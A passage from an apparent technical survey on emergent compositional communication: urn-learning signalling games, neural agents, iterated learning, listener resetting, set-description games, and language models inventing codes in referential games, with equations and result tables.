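Even this appearance is partly luck, because the learning rule treats the four objects as unrelated items. There are 24 ways to give them four different messages, and the rule reaches each of these codes equally often. Only eight of the codes use one symbol for colour and the other for shape. In the remaining 16, at least one symbol groups the red circle with the blue square.

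The philosopher Michael Franke, quoted by Freeborn, objected that nothing in such a model makes the parts of a signal "independently meaningful to the agents". The listener has a separate urn for each of the four messages, AA, AB, BA and BB. Adding a ball to AA does not affect AB, even though both messages begin with the symbol for red. Relabelling the urns 1 to 4 would not change how the listener learns.

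### Replacing one symbol

LaCroix (2022), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, turns this objection into a test. Suppose the four-object pair has learned the positional code, and the second speaker then starts sending a new symbol, C, instead of B for squares, so the message for the red square becomes AC. A listener that understood the parts could not interpret C but would still identify the object as red.

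The amount of information that a message m gives the listener is

I(m) = Σ P(o | m) log₂ [P(o | m) / P(o)]

where P(o) is the probability of each object before the message arrives, here ¼, and P(o | m) is the probability that the listener gives it afterwards. A message that identifies the object carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One that narrows the choice to the two red objects carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

| Message | Object | Bits for a listener with an urn per message | Bits for a listener that understands the parts |
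|---|---|---|---|
| AA | red circle | 2 | 2 |
| AC | red square | 0 | 1 |
| BA | blue circle | 2 | 2 |
| BC | blue square | 0 | 1 |
| average | | 1 | 1.5 |

The urn listener has never received AC, so it opens a new urn with one ball for each object and guesses. Because the symbol for "square" has changed, the listener can no longer use the information in the symbol for "red" either. It loses one bit on average, whereas a listener that understood the parts would lose only half a bit. LaCroix shows that the loss is the same whether the speaker has adopted a new symbol or has forgotten the old one and must relearn when to send a replacement.

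The same happens when the vocabulary grows. In another of LaCroix's examples, one speaker sends a verb and the other a noun. A listener who knows "pick up the book" but not "put down" should at least gather that "put down the book" has something to do with the book, but the urn listener gathers nothing from the message.

LaCroix concludes that the signals are compositional for the speakers but not for the listener, and that combining signals in a regular way cannot by itself produce compositional communication. The first half of this conclusion gives the speakers too much credit, because they too have a separate urn for every object. If they have never practised the red square, each draws A or B at random, so they send AB one time in four. If AB is also new to the listener, it answers "red square" one time in four. The pair therefore succeeds one time in 16, which is worse than if the listener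 ignored the message and guessed.

Gabriel defines compositionality separately for the sender and the receiver. A code is *sender-compositional* if some symbol is part of at least two messages. This condition is so weak that even the holistic code for the nine objects meets it, since three of its messages begin with B. The pair is *receiver-compositional* if, in addition, a change in how the listener responds to one of two messages that share a symbol directly changes how it responds to the other. Gabriel motivates this with a person who knows "circle" and "square" and learns to respond to "bring the red circle". If that person has no idea what to do on hearing "bring the red square", it is doubtful that they have learned the word "red".

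### Reward that spreads to similar messages

Franke's own remedy, published in 2014, was to let each success also strengthen similar pairs of objects and messages. The fullest account of it here comes from Brochhagen (2015), in *Minimal Requirements for Productive Compositional Signaling*. The agents talk about single values, such as red, as well as combinations. Two objects, or two messages, have similarity 1 if they are identical, s if they share a part, and 0 otherwise. When message m succeeds for object o, every pair of an object o′ and a message m′ gains

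reward × sim(o, o′) × sim(m, m′)

Suppose s is ½ and the agents have learned A for red, B for blue, D for circle and E for square, with 100 successes each, but have never described a red square. Each success with A for red has added ¼ of a ball to AE in the speaker's urn for the red square, because red resembles the red square and A resembles AE. Each success with E for square has added another ¼, so AE already has about 50 balls. The half-right messages AD and BE have 25 each, and BD has almost none.

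This is how the agents can produce a new message for a new object. But A and E alone also have 50 balls each, because each has succeeded for a similar object, so the speaker sends AE only a quarter of the time. In this example, AE's share is s/(1 + 2s), which cannot exceed one third whatever the value of s. That is why Franke needed a second parameter, which takes reward away from ambiguous and synonymous pairs. With it, according to Brochhagen, the agents reached a compositional code in at most half of the runs.

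LaCroix and Freeborn disagree about whether these agents would pass the replacement test. LaCroix argues that a new symbol still makes the rest of the message uninformative, while Freeborn holds that the familiar symbol remains informative. The answer seems to depend on when the new message gets its urn. If the urn for AC existed all along, every success with a message containing A has already added balls for red objects to it. If the modeller adds the urn only when C first appears, it starts empty, but later successes with other messages containing A will begin to fill it.

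Brochhagen has a different complaint, which is that Franke's agents learn about particular symbols but not about patterns. Someone who has learned how "red" combines with "car" should find it easier to combine "orange" with "bike", although the two phrases have no word in common. Brochhagen therefore lets reward spread in two ways. It reaches pairs that share a part in the same place, and also pairs built in the same way, such as any two-symbol message for any two-part object. The amount added is

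reward × π × P(m | o)

where π is a small number and P(m | o) is the probability with which the speaker already chose the successful message. Established habits thus spread more than lucky guesses.

The simulations used six objects, three simple and three complex, for example a circle, a square, a triangle and a red version of each. Three messages had a single symbol each, and the other three paired each of those symbols with the same extra symbol. The agents started with some words already in place. The table shows how many runs out of 100 ended in a compositional code after a million rounds.

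| π | Agents start with words for all three shapes | Agents start with words for one shape and its red version | Agents start with words for two shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 48 | 31 | 26 |
| 0.03 | 58 | 39 | 2 |

The result in the top row is close to chance. If the words for the three shapes are fixed, there are six ways to assign the remaining messages to the red objects, and only one is compositional. Of the 92 runs in which ordinary urn learners communicated well, 16 were compositional, about one in six. With the reward spread, 58 of 73 such runs were compositional.

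In the bottom right cell, where the agents knew two shapes but had no example of how a simple word relates to a complex one, a π of 0.03 spread reward to so many wrong pairs that only two runs produced a working code. Brochhagen also acknowledges that the method presupposes structured meanings, since the agents can already tell that a red circle contains a circle. The agents practised all six objects, so the table measures how often practice leads to a regular code, not how the agents handle an object they have never seen.

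### Listeners that learn about single symbols

Freeborn argues that there was no reason to expect the original listeners to understand the parts of a message, because in the model they can learn only about whole messages. The remedy is to change what the listener can learn and keep the speakers the same.

The *minimalist* listener has one urn for each symbol in each position. With the four-object code, it has urns for red, blue, circle and square instead of one for each of the four messages. If it correctly answers "red circle" to AA, it adds a red-circle ball to both the urn for red and the urn for circle.

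Drawing in proportion to the number of balls no longer works. After long practice, the urn for red contains red circles and red squares in equal numbers, and the urn for circle contains red circles and blue circles. If the listener pools the two, it answers "red circle" only half the time. Freeborn therefore uses a softmax, which exaggerates differences:

P(o) = exp(x(o)/T) / Σ exp(x(o′)/T)

Here x(o) is the number of balls for object o in the two urns together, and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the listener favours the leading answer. If training has put n balls for each practised object into each of its urns, the counts for AA are 2n for the red circle, n for the red square, n for the blue circle and 0 for the blue square. When n is five times T, the listener answers "red circle" 98.7 per cent of the time.

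In Freeborn's simulation, a new symbol replaced an old one after 50,000 rounds. The minimalist listener lost almost exactly half a bit of information, as a listener that understands the parts should, and the conventional listener lost almost one bit.

The *generalist* listener keeps urns for single symbols and for whole messages, so in effect it learns how often each combination of symbols and answers occurs. It chooses its answer from the whole message, as the conventional listener does, and reaches a perfect code just as often. Its response to a new symbol depends on an extra assumption. In one version, it learns every combination containing the new symbol from scratch and loses almost one bit of information. In the other, it assumes that the new symbol is independent of the familiar one and loses only half a bit. The second version then takes longer to relearn the full message, because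 what it learned earlier still strongly influences its choices.

In the version that starts from scratch, the listener has learned what "red" on its own indicates, yet it fails LaCroix's test as badly as one that never learned it, because it doesn't use that knowledge when the rest of the message is unfamiliar. Failing the test is therefore evidence of how a listener uses part of a message, but not conclusive evidence that it hasn't learned what that part means.

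Passing the test doesn't guarantee success on unseen combinations either. Suppose the minimalist listener has practised the nine-object positional code without the red square, and then receives AB, the message for red square. Its urn for red contains only red circles and red triangles, and its urn for square contains only blue squares and green squares. These four wrong answers have n balls each and the right one has none, so the listener almost never answers "red square", even though it responds to both parts of the message.

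The problem is that its answers have no parts. Suppose instead that the listener names the colour and the shape separately, as many neural listeners do, and puts a colour ball and a shape ball into each urn. For AB, red has 2n balls, while blue and green have n each from the squares. Square also has twice as many balls as circle or triangle. If n is again five times T, the listener answers "red square" 97 per cent of the time.

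| Listener | Right after the colour symbol is replaced | Right on AB if the red square is unseen |
|---|---|---|
| one urn per message | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| one urn per symbol, answers name whole objects | 1 in 3 | almost never |
| one urn per symbol, answers name colour and shape | 1 in 3 | 97% |

The number of colours and shapes matters too. With two of each, red and blue would tie, because the only squares the listener has practised are blue. With 100 of each, red would have 99 times as many balls as any other colour. This may partly explain why the networks of Chaabouni and colleagues succeeded on unseen objects only in large worlds, though those networks learn in a more complicated way.

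In 2020, Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms instead changed the game so that the listener sometimes needs only one part of the message. In some rounds only the colour matters, in some only the shape, and in some both. An extra agent on the speaking side decides which of the two speakers may send a symbol, and an extra agent on the listening side decides which aspect of the listener's answer to use. As Gabriel describes the model, a listener that receives only the symbol for red picks at random one of the two urns for messages about red objects and draws from it. If the colour is right, the listener adds a ball to that urn, which it also uses when it receives the full message.

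Practice with single symbols can therefore teach the listener a combination it has never received. Drawing a red-square ball from the urn for "red" plus "square" succeeds whether the round is about colour or shape, while drawing a red-circle ball succeeds only when the round is about colour, so red-square balls should gradually make up most of the urn. LaCroix accepts that this game can produce compositional communication, but attributes this to the extra agents, which act on parts of a simpler game, rather than to the form of the signals.

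### The price in built-in structure

All these remedies give the agents something that the original urn learners lacked. Franke's and Brochhagen's agents start with a measure of which objects are alike. The extra agents of Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms already treat colour and shape separately. Freeborn's listeners receive messages divided into symbols and have a place to store what each symbol indicates.

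Freeborn considers the objection that this hard-wires the solution. He replies that the new listeners are more general, since they could also learn other logical relations, such as "one or the other but not both". The generalist could learn that relation because it also stores whole messages. But the minimalist adds up the evidence from each symbol separately, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network of this kind cannot compute it. The minimalist's design does favour messages whose parts each narrow down the answer.

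Freeborn accepts a related objection, that the final answer still depends on the whole message, but this is also true of anyone who understands a sentence. Whether the listener works out the answer from the parts matters, because it could then still understand some of the message when one part is missing.

### Whether the objection applies to neural networks

The minimalist listener is a very small neural network, with the symbols as its input, the answers as its output and the ball counts as its weights. Larger networks share weights in a similar way. When a neural listener practises the red circle, it adjusts weights that it also uses for every other message beginning with A, so the objection that practice on one message leaves all the others untouched doesn't apply. Weight sharing also means that almost any neural listener counts as receiver-compositional on Gabriel's definition, even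 before it has learned anything useful. A related weakness, which Gabriel notes, is that the definition doesn't require the two responses to change in the same direction.

Networks also differ from urns in how well they memorise. In *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, Perkins (2021) wrote several codes by hand for objects with five attributes of ten values each, and measured how long speaker networks took to learn them. In the regular code, each value had its own four-symbol word, and a message consisted of five words. The six standard networks in one comparison all took more than 20 times as long to learn a holistic code as the regular one. A lookup table, which stores each message separately as an urn learner does, took only 6 per cent longer.

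Perkins also disguised the regular code in several ways and tested people on some of the disguised codes. They learned codes for coloured shapes, with three-letter English abbreviations as words, and then had to write the messages for three combinations they had not seen. The network in the table is a single-layer recurrent network.

| Code | Network's learning time (regular code = 1) | Lookup table's learning time | People's accuracy on unseen combinations |
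|---|---|---|---|
| symbols rearranged in the same way in every message | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| order of the words depends on the last attribute | 1.6 | 1.02 | 70% |
| symbols mixed by a fixed random projection | 2.2 | 0.98 | 4% |
| each symbol added to the running total of those before it | 7 | 0.98 | 2% |
| holistic | over 20 | 1.06 | not tested |

The network coped fairly well with the random projection, which mixes all the symbols of a message together and which people found impenetrable. So networks exploit regularities that an urn learner would miss, but a person might not call these regularities the parts of the message. The evidence is also indirect, because Perkins measured how fast speakers learned, not what listeners understood. People didn't do better than networks in every respect, either. When the words were made-up strings instead of abbreviations, people got at most 6 per cent of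 the unseen combinations right in any of the disguised codes.

Sharing weights thus allows a neural listener to understand the parts of a message but does not guarantee that it will. The listener with the highly entangled code in the previous section also shared its weights, yet it could hardly identify a colour from any single symbol.

### Tests of the listener

The most direct test is to send one symbol alone. A listener that understands A in the first position as "red" should name the colour correctly but only guess the shape. However, if every message in training had two symbols, a network may respond erratically to a message with one, even if it has learned what A means. Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms avoid this problem with a game in which single-symbol messages are a normal part of play.

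Blanking out a symbol within a message of normal length comes close to LaCroix's test. Kaszyński did this with the code for balls that differ in elasticity and friction. After training a speaker whose two symbols mostly encoded one property each, Kaszyński froze it and trained new listeners to judge whether ball 1's elasticity value was higher than ball 2's friction value, a question the original listeners had never faced. The new listeners were right 93.8 per cent of the time.

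| Blanked symbol | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| elasticity of ball 1 (needed) | 14.7 |
| friction of ball 1 (not needed) | 0.4 |
| elasticity of ball 2 (not needed) | 2.9 |
| friction of ball 2 (needed) | 15.2 |

The listeners could therefore read the elasticity of ball 1 from a message whose other symbol was missing. The 15-point fall in accuracy is about as small as one could expect when a needed symbol is missing. With five levels of each property, a listener that knew only one of the two values could be right at most 76 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how the test treats ties, and these listeners were right about 79 per cent of the time.

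This is good evidence that the speaker's symbols can be used separately, but weaker evidence about listeners in general. The new question never required the friction of ball 1, so the listeners had learned in training to ignore that symbol, and its absence could hardly affect their answers. A stricter test would blank one symbol for a listener trained to use both, and check whether it still got the property described by the other symbol right.

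Kaszyński also trained new listeners to name a ball's elasticity level from a single message. On unseen combinations they were right only 23 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Kaszyński infers that the code expresses comparisons between balls rather than absolute values. That is hard to accept, because each speaker saw only its own ball, so a listener could use a message in a comparison only if it carried information about that ball's elasticity. The new listeners more probably failed because of how they learned the task.

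*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) trained new listeners on a frozen speaker's messages, as Chaabouni and colleagues did. It trained 30 new listeners with each speaker for 1,000 steps and recorded how quickly they succeeded. Fast learning suggests that the code has parts a listener can reuse, but testing whether listeners understand those parts requires withholding some combinations from the new listeners as well.

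Another test would be to replace the speaker's symbol for red, let the listener practise the new symbol with circles only, and then test it on red squares and red triangles. A listener that understands parts needs to learn only the new symbol, while one that treats messages as wholes has to relearn each message that contains it. Auersperger and Pecina's experiment with a rare colour, described earlier, came close to this. Their network with attention did far better than the standard one on rare values, and the difference came entirely from the listener because all the listeners learned the same handwritten code.

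## Training conditions that lead agents to recombine symbols

Agents can earn full reward without developing a code with reusable parts. Researchers have therefore varied the agents' symbols, their partners, how long they train and what they have to talk about, and some of these changes have large effects.

### Small vocabularies and small networks

With nine symbols, the speaker in the nine-object world could give each object its own symbol and ignore the second place in the message. With only three, it has to use both places, so each symbol appears in the messages for several objects. Bailey and colleagues call this *productivity pressure*. They consider it clear that compositional codes cannot emerge unless the vocabulary is smaller than the number of meanings.

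The survey's claim about symbols is compatible with the finding by Chaabouni and colleagues that agents in large worlds needed several times as many messages as objects, because a small set of symbols can form many messages. In a world of 10,000 objects, a speaker with 100 symbols has too few to give each object its own, so it must combine them. If each message has three symbols, the speaker can form a million messages. That is 100 times the number of objects, which leaves many spare messages for trial and error.

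Calling a small vocabulary "clearly necessary" may be too strong. In one version of the dialogue game that Cogswell and colleagues studied, each agent had 64 symbols for 64 objects, so the speaker could have named every object with a single symbol. Replacing agents during training still improved accuracy on unseen pairs of values. A small vocabulary is also not sufficient, since all 362,880 codes for the nine objects, including the non-compositional ones, use only three symbols.

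The size of the networks could matter for a similar reason. A speaker that can store nine facts can memorise a separate message for each object. One that can store only six has to learn a positional code instead, and one that can store fewer cannot learn even that. According to *From Signals to Structure*, a 2020 study by Resnick and colleagues found that compositionality depends on the capacity of both the channel and the networks, and that an intermediate range works best.

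Other experiments suggest that shrinking the networks has a limited effect on generalisation. Conklin and Smith's smallest networks developed the most regular codes but did no better on unseen meanings than larger ones. Smaller networks did not help at all in the small worlds that Chaabouni and colleagues used.

### Partners who have to learn the code

A code is more likely to become regular if new agents keep having to learn it. In a world of 100 colours and 100 shapes, a newcomer could work out an entire positional code from as few as 101 messages. The first 100 would cover every colour and every shape once, and the last would show which position encodes colour. A newcomer to a holistic code would have to learn practically all 10,000 messages.

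The speaker also benefits from a regular code while its partner is learning. As with strangers, a new listener can work out a positional code for all nine objects from four suitable messages. If the code is holistic, a listener that knows four messages must guess among the other five objects and gets one right on average, so the pair succeeds with five objects instead of nine. REINFORCE therefore favours regular messages during this period. The advantage disappears once the listener has memorised all nine messages, unless the experimenter introduces another new listener.

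Li and Bowling replaced agents during training in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*. According to Cogswell and colleagues, replacing agents made the codes easier to teach, which made them more compositional.

Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, used a chain of networks in which each generation learned from the one before, a process known as *iterated learning* in research on the evolution of human language. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* attributes the preference for compositional codes to the networks' weak initial training. The likely reason is that a network with little training learns patterns shared by many messages before it learns the exceptions, so the exceptions tend to get lost. This fits Perkins's finding that standard networks took over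 20 times as long to learn a holistic code as a regular one.

Cogswell and colleagues used a population instead of a chain. Five speakers and five listeners played in random pairs. After every 25,000 passes through the training data, the researchers erased everything that one speaker and one listener had learned. These two agents could then learn the code only by playing with experienced partners.

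After eight generations, populations in which agents were replaced did better on unseen pairs of values than either single pairs of agents or populations without replacement. This held for every combination of vocabulary and memory that the researchers tried. It made little difference whether they replaced the oldest agents, the least successful ones or a random choice.

The newcomers seemed to learn the existing code rather than invent their own. In one example, a speaker that had trained for about 3,000 passes in an established population used a partly compositional code, while a speaker with the same training but only one partner did not. The newcomer also made the same mistakes as an older speaker, for instance with green circles and red triangles, so a population can pass on its errors.

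Even the best population failed on more than half of the unseen pairs. Its small vocabulary and lack of memory may partly explain why it did better than the others.

Ease of learning alone would favour a useless code that has the same message for every object. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* describes compositional codes as a compromise between pressure to be simple, which produces ambiguous codes if it acts alone, and pressure to distinguish everything, which alone produces holistic ones.

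The researchers tested this idea on images of three-dimensional scenes. In ordinary iterated learning, a new speaker copies the old speaker's messages. Here, the new speaker could change the code as long as the old listener would reconstruct the same picture from its messages. The researchers also tried making the listener reconstruct the picture after every symbol, and rewarding new speakers for sending messages that differed from one another.

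| Training | Topsim |
|---|---|
| no new generations | 0.244 |
| new speakers copy the messages | 0.257 |
| new speakers copy the reconstructed pictures | 0.283 |
| as above, with both other changes | 0.292 |

On a second set of images, topsim rose from 0.133 without new generations to 0.153 with all three changes. The improvements were consistent across ten runs but small.

### Keeping the listener from overfitting

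New listeners may also help because a listener that trains for too long memorises the practised messages, and training then no longer pushes the speaker to make them regular. Rita and colleagues formalised this idea by splitting the training loss of a reconstruction game into two parts.

Let ρ(o | m) be the probability that the listener gives to object o after receiving message m. The loss is the average of −log ρ(o | m) over the objects shown and the messages sent. It is 0 if the listener is always certain and right. Now let ρ*(o | m) be the answer of the perfect listener described earlier, which follows Bayes' rule. For any object and message,

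−log ρ(o | m) = −log ρ*(o | m) + log [ρ*(o | m) / ρ(o | m)]

This is true because the two log ρ* terms cancel out. Since ρ* gives the true probabilities of the objects for each message, the average of the first term is the conditional entropy of the object given the message. For the second term, take one message at a time and average over the objects that could have produced it. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. So

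loss = H(object | message) + average over messages of D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The first part is the information missing from the messages. The second part measures how far the listener's interpretation of the messages is from the speaker's use of them. Neither part can be negative.

In the positional code where B stands for both blue and green, six of the nine objects share their message with one other object. Each of these six leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the first part of the loss is 6/9, or 0.67 bits. If the listener reads B as blue with a probability of 90 per cent and as green with 10 per cent, when the true figures are 50 and 50, the divergence is 0.74 bits for each ambiguous message, or 0.49 bits averaged over all nine objects. The total loss is 1.16 bits.

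Collisions therefore add to the first part. Swaps add only to the second, because a listener that swaps blue and green misreads messages that contain all the necessary information.

The speaker can reduce both parts, but the listener can reduce only the second. If the listener were always perfect, the second part would be zero and the speaker would only have to avoid ambiguity, and all 362,880 codes for the nine objects are unambiguous. An imperfect listener gives the speaker a reason to use symbols consistently. If most messages starting with A have been about red objects, a listener that hasn't yet memorised them will take A as evidence of red, so the speaker does better by using A for the next red object too.

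Rita and colleagues tested this on objects with six attributes of ten values each. They trained the agents on 4,000 of the million possible objects, with messages of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten. To estimate the first part of the loss, they froze the speaker and trained a new listener on its messages until it stopped improving. They took the rest of the original listener's loss as the second part.

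In ordinary training, the missing information quickly fell to almost zero for both practised and unseen objects. The listener's divergence kept falling for practised objects but rose for unseen ones. In the red square example, the speaker sent a message it used for no other object, but the listener misread it. The unique message does not show that the speaker recombined its symbols, because an arbitrary new string would also be unambiguous.

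The researchers then reduced the weight of the second part of the speaker's training, which adapts the speaker to its listener. When they removed this part entirely, accuracy on unseen objects was 15 percentage points lower than with the usual weight. Adapting to the listener therefore helped generalisation, as long as the listener had not overfitted.

Researchers controlled overfitting by resetting the listener after every update of the speaker and retraining it for a fixed number of steps. With fewer than 50 steps, the listener learned too little for the pair to communicate well. Between 50 and 250 steps, accuracy was high on both training objects and unseen ones. With more than 250 steps, accuracy on unseen objects collapsed. Training the listener continuously, as most experiments do, produced codes about as poor as those from the most overfitted listeners.

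The table compares this method with standard ways of limiting overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights, and layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network.

| Treatment of the listener | Values right on unseen objects | Topsim | Divergence on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous training | 58% | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| weight decay | 72% | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| weight decay, no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 | 2.12 |
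| reset, training stopped when accuracy on separate objects peaked | 95% | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| reset, best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Similar restrictions on the speaker helped much less. Resetting the listener so often takes a lot of compute, and the methods that need less achieved only part of the improvement.

The percentages are accuracies on single attribute values, not whole objects. If errors on the six attributes were independent, 58 per cent accuracy would mean about 4 per cent of whole objects were entirely correct, and 95 per cent would mean about 74 per cent were.

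The test is also easier than the red-square test in one respect. Each pair of values, such as red and square, appeared in about 40 of the 4,000 training objects, so only the full combination of six values was new to the agents.

Rita and colleagues varied the listener's training and found that codes with a higher topsim generalised better. They suggest that Chaabouni and colleagues found no such relationship because continuous training produces only a narrow range of overfitted codes. Rita and colleagues also measured generalisation with a newly trained listener instead of the speaker's original partner, which may matter as much. Chaabouni and colleagues also found strong correlations when they used new listeners, so the two results may agree.

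Resetting the listener also helped with photographs, especially when training data were scarce. With a hundredth of the usual training images, it raised accuracy from 39 to 69 per cent on pictures of faces and from 51 to 64 per cent on ImageNet's varied photographs. Higher accuracy did not come with higher topsim, and the tests used new photographs rather than withheld combinations of known attributes.

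### Games about shared properties

Agents never need to say "blue" by itself if every message is about one object. Mu and Goodman (2021) changed this by making the speaker describe a set of targets. Suppose the speaker sees a blue circle and a blue square, and the listener has to pick out a blue triangle from among red and green objects. Naming the circle and the square would not help the listener, so the speaker needs a message for what the two objects have in common.

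This wasn't enough to produce fully compositional codes. According to *CtD*, Mu and Goodman's codes reached an adjusted mutual information of at most 0.66 out of 1.

*CtD* therefore adds a second step, in a method called Composition through Decomposition. In the first step, all the targets in a round share exactly one value, and the agents learn a separate word for each value. In the second step, they use these words together to describe combinations of values.

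The speaker keeps its words in a *codebook*, a set of learned points in the same space as its internal representations of images. To describe several targets, it averages their representations and picks the nearest codebook entry, or several of the nearest entries if it is sending several words. Averaging a blue circle with a blue square should preserve what they share and blur the difference in shape.

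The researchers excluded the final test's descriptions from training in the second step. They compared three kinds of training in several worlds. In one world, they drew the objects as QR codes so that the attributes were not visibly separate. The table gives accuracy on new descriptions.

| World | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| five attributes of ten values, as lists | 25% | 100% | 100% |
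| coloured shapes, as images | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

Agents that had learned only single words could immediately describe most new combinations. Further training improved performance on coloured shapes but slightly reduced it on digits. The researchers attribute this drop partly to the difficulty of optimising the codebook and the game together.

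The codes were also highly regular. Concept best matching, which pairs each symbol with one value, gave a perfect 1.00 in the first two worlds after the first step alone. Bosdis was 0.98 for the lists and 0.84 for the coloured shapes, but posdis was below 0.1 for both, so the symbols could appear in any order.

With the QR codes, by contrast, agents that skipped the first step got 98 per cent of new combinations right, but their concept best matching score was only 0.17. This is another case of agents succeeding without clear words for the experimenter's values. They might have described patches of black and white without discovering the attributes at all.

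The excellent results in the other worlds depend on a good deal of help. The experimenter must know the values in advance to assemble sets that share exactly one. The codebook has as many entries as there are values, and each message has as many places as a description has parts. The agents still choose the words and learn to recognise each value, but they don't have to discover what kinds of things are worth naming.

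When the researchers replaced the sets of targets with a single target per round in the first step, the codebook agents' compositionality scores fell almost to chance, although their accuracy hardly changed. Results were less clear with photographs of everyday scenes, where the agents had to name two of 80 kinds of object.

The test may also be less strict than it looks, because the researchers split the data for the first step at random. The agents may therefore have seen red squares while learning the words for red and square, in which case only the description "red square" was new to them.

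### Noise and more complicated scenes

Researchers have also tried adding noise to the channel, because a code in which each remaining symbol is informative should have an advantage when symbols may go missing. In the nine-object world, this advantage depends on the reward. When one of the two symbols is missing and the listener knows which, both the positional code and the holistic code described earlier leave three possible objects. If only a completely correct answer is rewarded, the listener succeeds one time in three with either code.

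If the agents earn credit for each correct value, the positional code does better than the holistic code. The listener always gets one attribute right and guesses the other, so it names 67 per cent of the values correctly, compared with at most 53 per cent with the holistic code.

Noise can also encourage agents to repeat themselves, which doesn't require messages to have meaningful parts. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) describes earlier work in which noisy channels led to redundant codes that let listeners repair damaged messages.

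One study tested what happens when agents need to say more than they did in training. Agents were trained on images of one coloured shape, with messages of three or four symbols, and then tested on images of two shapes. When the listener chose among 100 candidates, agents trained with REINFORCE scored 86.5 per cent with one shape and 45.5 per cent with two. With handwritten digits, the score fell from 86.9 to 25.7 per cent.

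Samiei and colleagues distinguish the problem of unseen combinations, in which the number of attributes to communicate stays the same, from the problem of communicating more attributes than before. An agent might correctly describe a red square it has never seen and still be unable to describe a red square next to a blue circle, because it has never had to describe two objects in one message.

One solution lets the speaker revise its message before sending it. The speaker first learns a code by playing both speaker and listener, so it has its own network for interpreting messages. At test time, it adjusts the part that produces messages until that network can pick out the target from the other candidates. The speaker can also use up to 15 symbols, while the listener stays the same.

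With two shapes, these speakers scored about 10 percentage points higher than those trained with REINFORCE, and with two digits up to 35 points higher. Longer messages helped these speakers but not those that couldn't adapt. Part of the advantage with digits came from the design and training of the networks, which already scored 42 per cent without adaptation.

In the main version, the speaker also sees the other candidates, unlike speakers in most games, and may need hundreds of training steps before it sends a message. The method is better evidence that existing codes can be made more precise than that agents can spontaneously extend them.

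### Language models as agents

Language models can play the same games without changing their weights. In *From Signals to Structure*, two copies of gpt-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. Both could see their last 20 rounds, and in some versions each also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words. The table gives average accuracy over the last 50 rounds, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

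| Possible messages | With a notebook | Without a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

When there were exactly as many messages as objects, the eight runs in each version tended either to succeed fairly well or to get stuck early. Extra messages helped, as they do with agents trained from scratch, but too many caused problems for models without a notebook. The figures for 25 and 64 messages come from only three runs each, so the differences between them are uncertain.

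Most models stored a list of whole messages instead of building messages from parts. Topographic similarity (topsim) averaged 0.10 in the setting with the highest accuracy. A list was enough because each object was the target about 25 times in 200 rounds and the researchers did not withhold any combinations.

One exception was a run with 25 messages, in which the speaker's notebook assigned A to red, C to blue, D to circle, E to square and B to small. The speaker planned to name colour and shape, and to mention size only when necessary, so it could presumably describe its first red square as AE. But its listener kept a list of whole messages and still got 88 per cent right by using the four candidates to resolve ambiguities.

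*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* tested unseen objects with GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener. Each object was a string of four letters, each with eight possible values, and each message was a string of twelve symbols from a vocabulary of two, so there were 4,096 possible objects and 4,096 possible messages. A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, periodically rewrote each player's instructions after reading that player's record of successes and failures.

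After 1,200 rounds, the listener identified 90.6 per cent of unseen objects when choosing from eight candidates. A listener without the code could get 58.9 per cent by using repeated blocks of symbols to detect repeated letters. The models used a mostly positional code with three symbols for each letter, and its topsim was 95 per cent of the value for a perfect code. These results are good evidence that the models recombined symbols, although the letters were already separate in the input.

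A second game had 216 objects, each made of three letters with six possible values, and messages of eight binary symbols. A positional code would need nine symbols, three for each letter. The speaker can still use a regular code by treating the letters as digits in base six and writing the resulting number in binary. For example, the digits 3, 5 and 4 make 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, which is 10001110 in binary. In this code, changing one letter can change symbols anywhere in the message.

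At first, the models got at most 11.2 per cent of unseen objects right, where guessing among 20 candidates would give 5 per cent. The listener couldn't discover the speaker's arithmetic rule, but it scored 96.8 per cent when the researchers told it the rule.

The researchers then penalised speakers for reusing messages, let the listener keep successful rounds in view for longer, and trained the speaker first. One of the ten runs reached 87.8 per cent, while the other nine averaged 14.1 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the instructions, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3 per cent.

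These language models could use a code that would be very hard for a network trained from scratch. Kharitonov and Baroni's listener, for instance, mostly failed to recover colours and shapes from a code based on sums and differences. But language models have already learned arithmetic from human text, as well as words that combine freely. Their success shows that they can apply these abilities to unfamiliar symbols, but it can't explain how the ability to recombine symbols arises.

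In the first game, the speaker's and listener's instructions both numbered the letters in the order given and wrote each number in binary. The two rewriting processes had no access to each other's records, but they used the same model, and binary numbering is an obvious choice for a model trained on text about computers. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not show how much of the structure came from the models' prior training.

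Playing together mattered, however. When neither agent could see its recent rounds during training, the speaker's instructions still contained a clear code, but the listener's instructions were not to assume one. Accuracy on unseen objects was only 45.1 per cent. The code may have come from prior knowledge, but the listener needed evidence from the game before relying on it.
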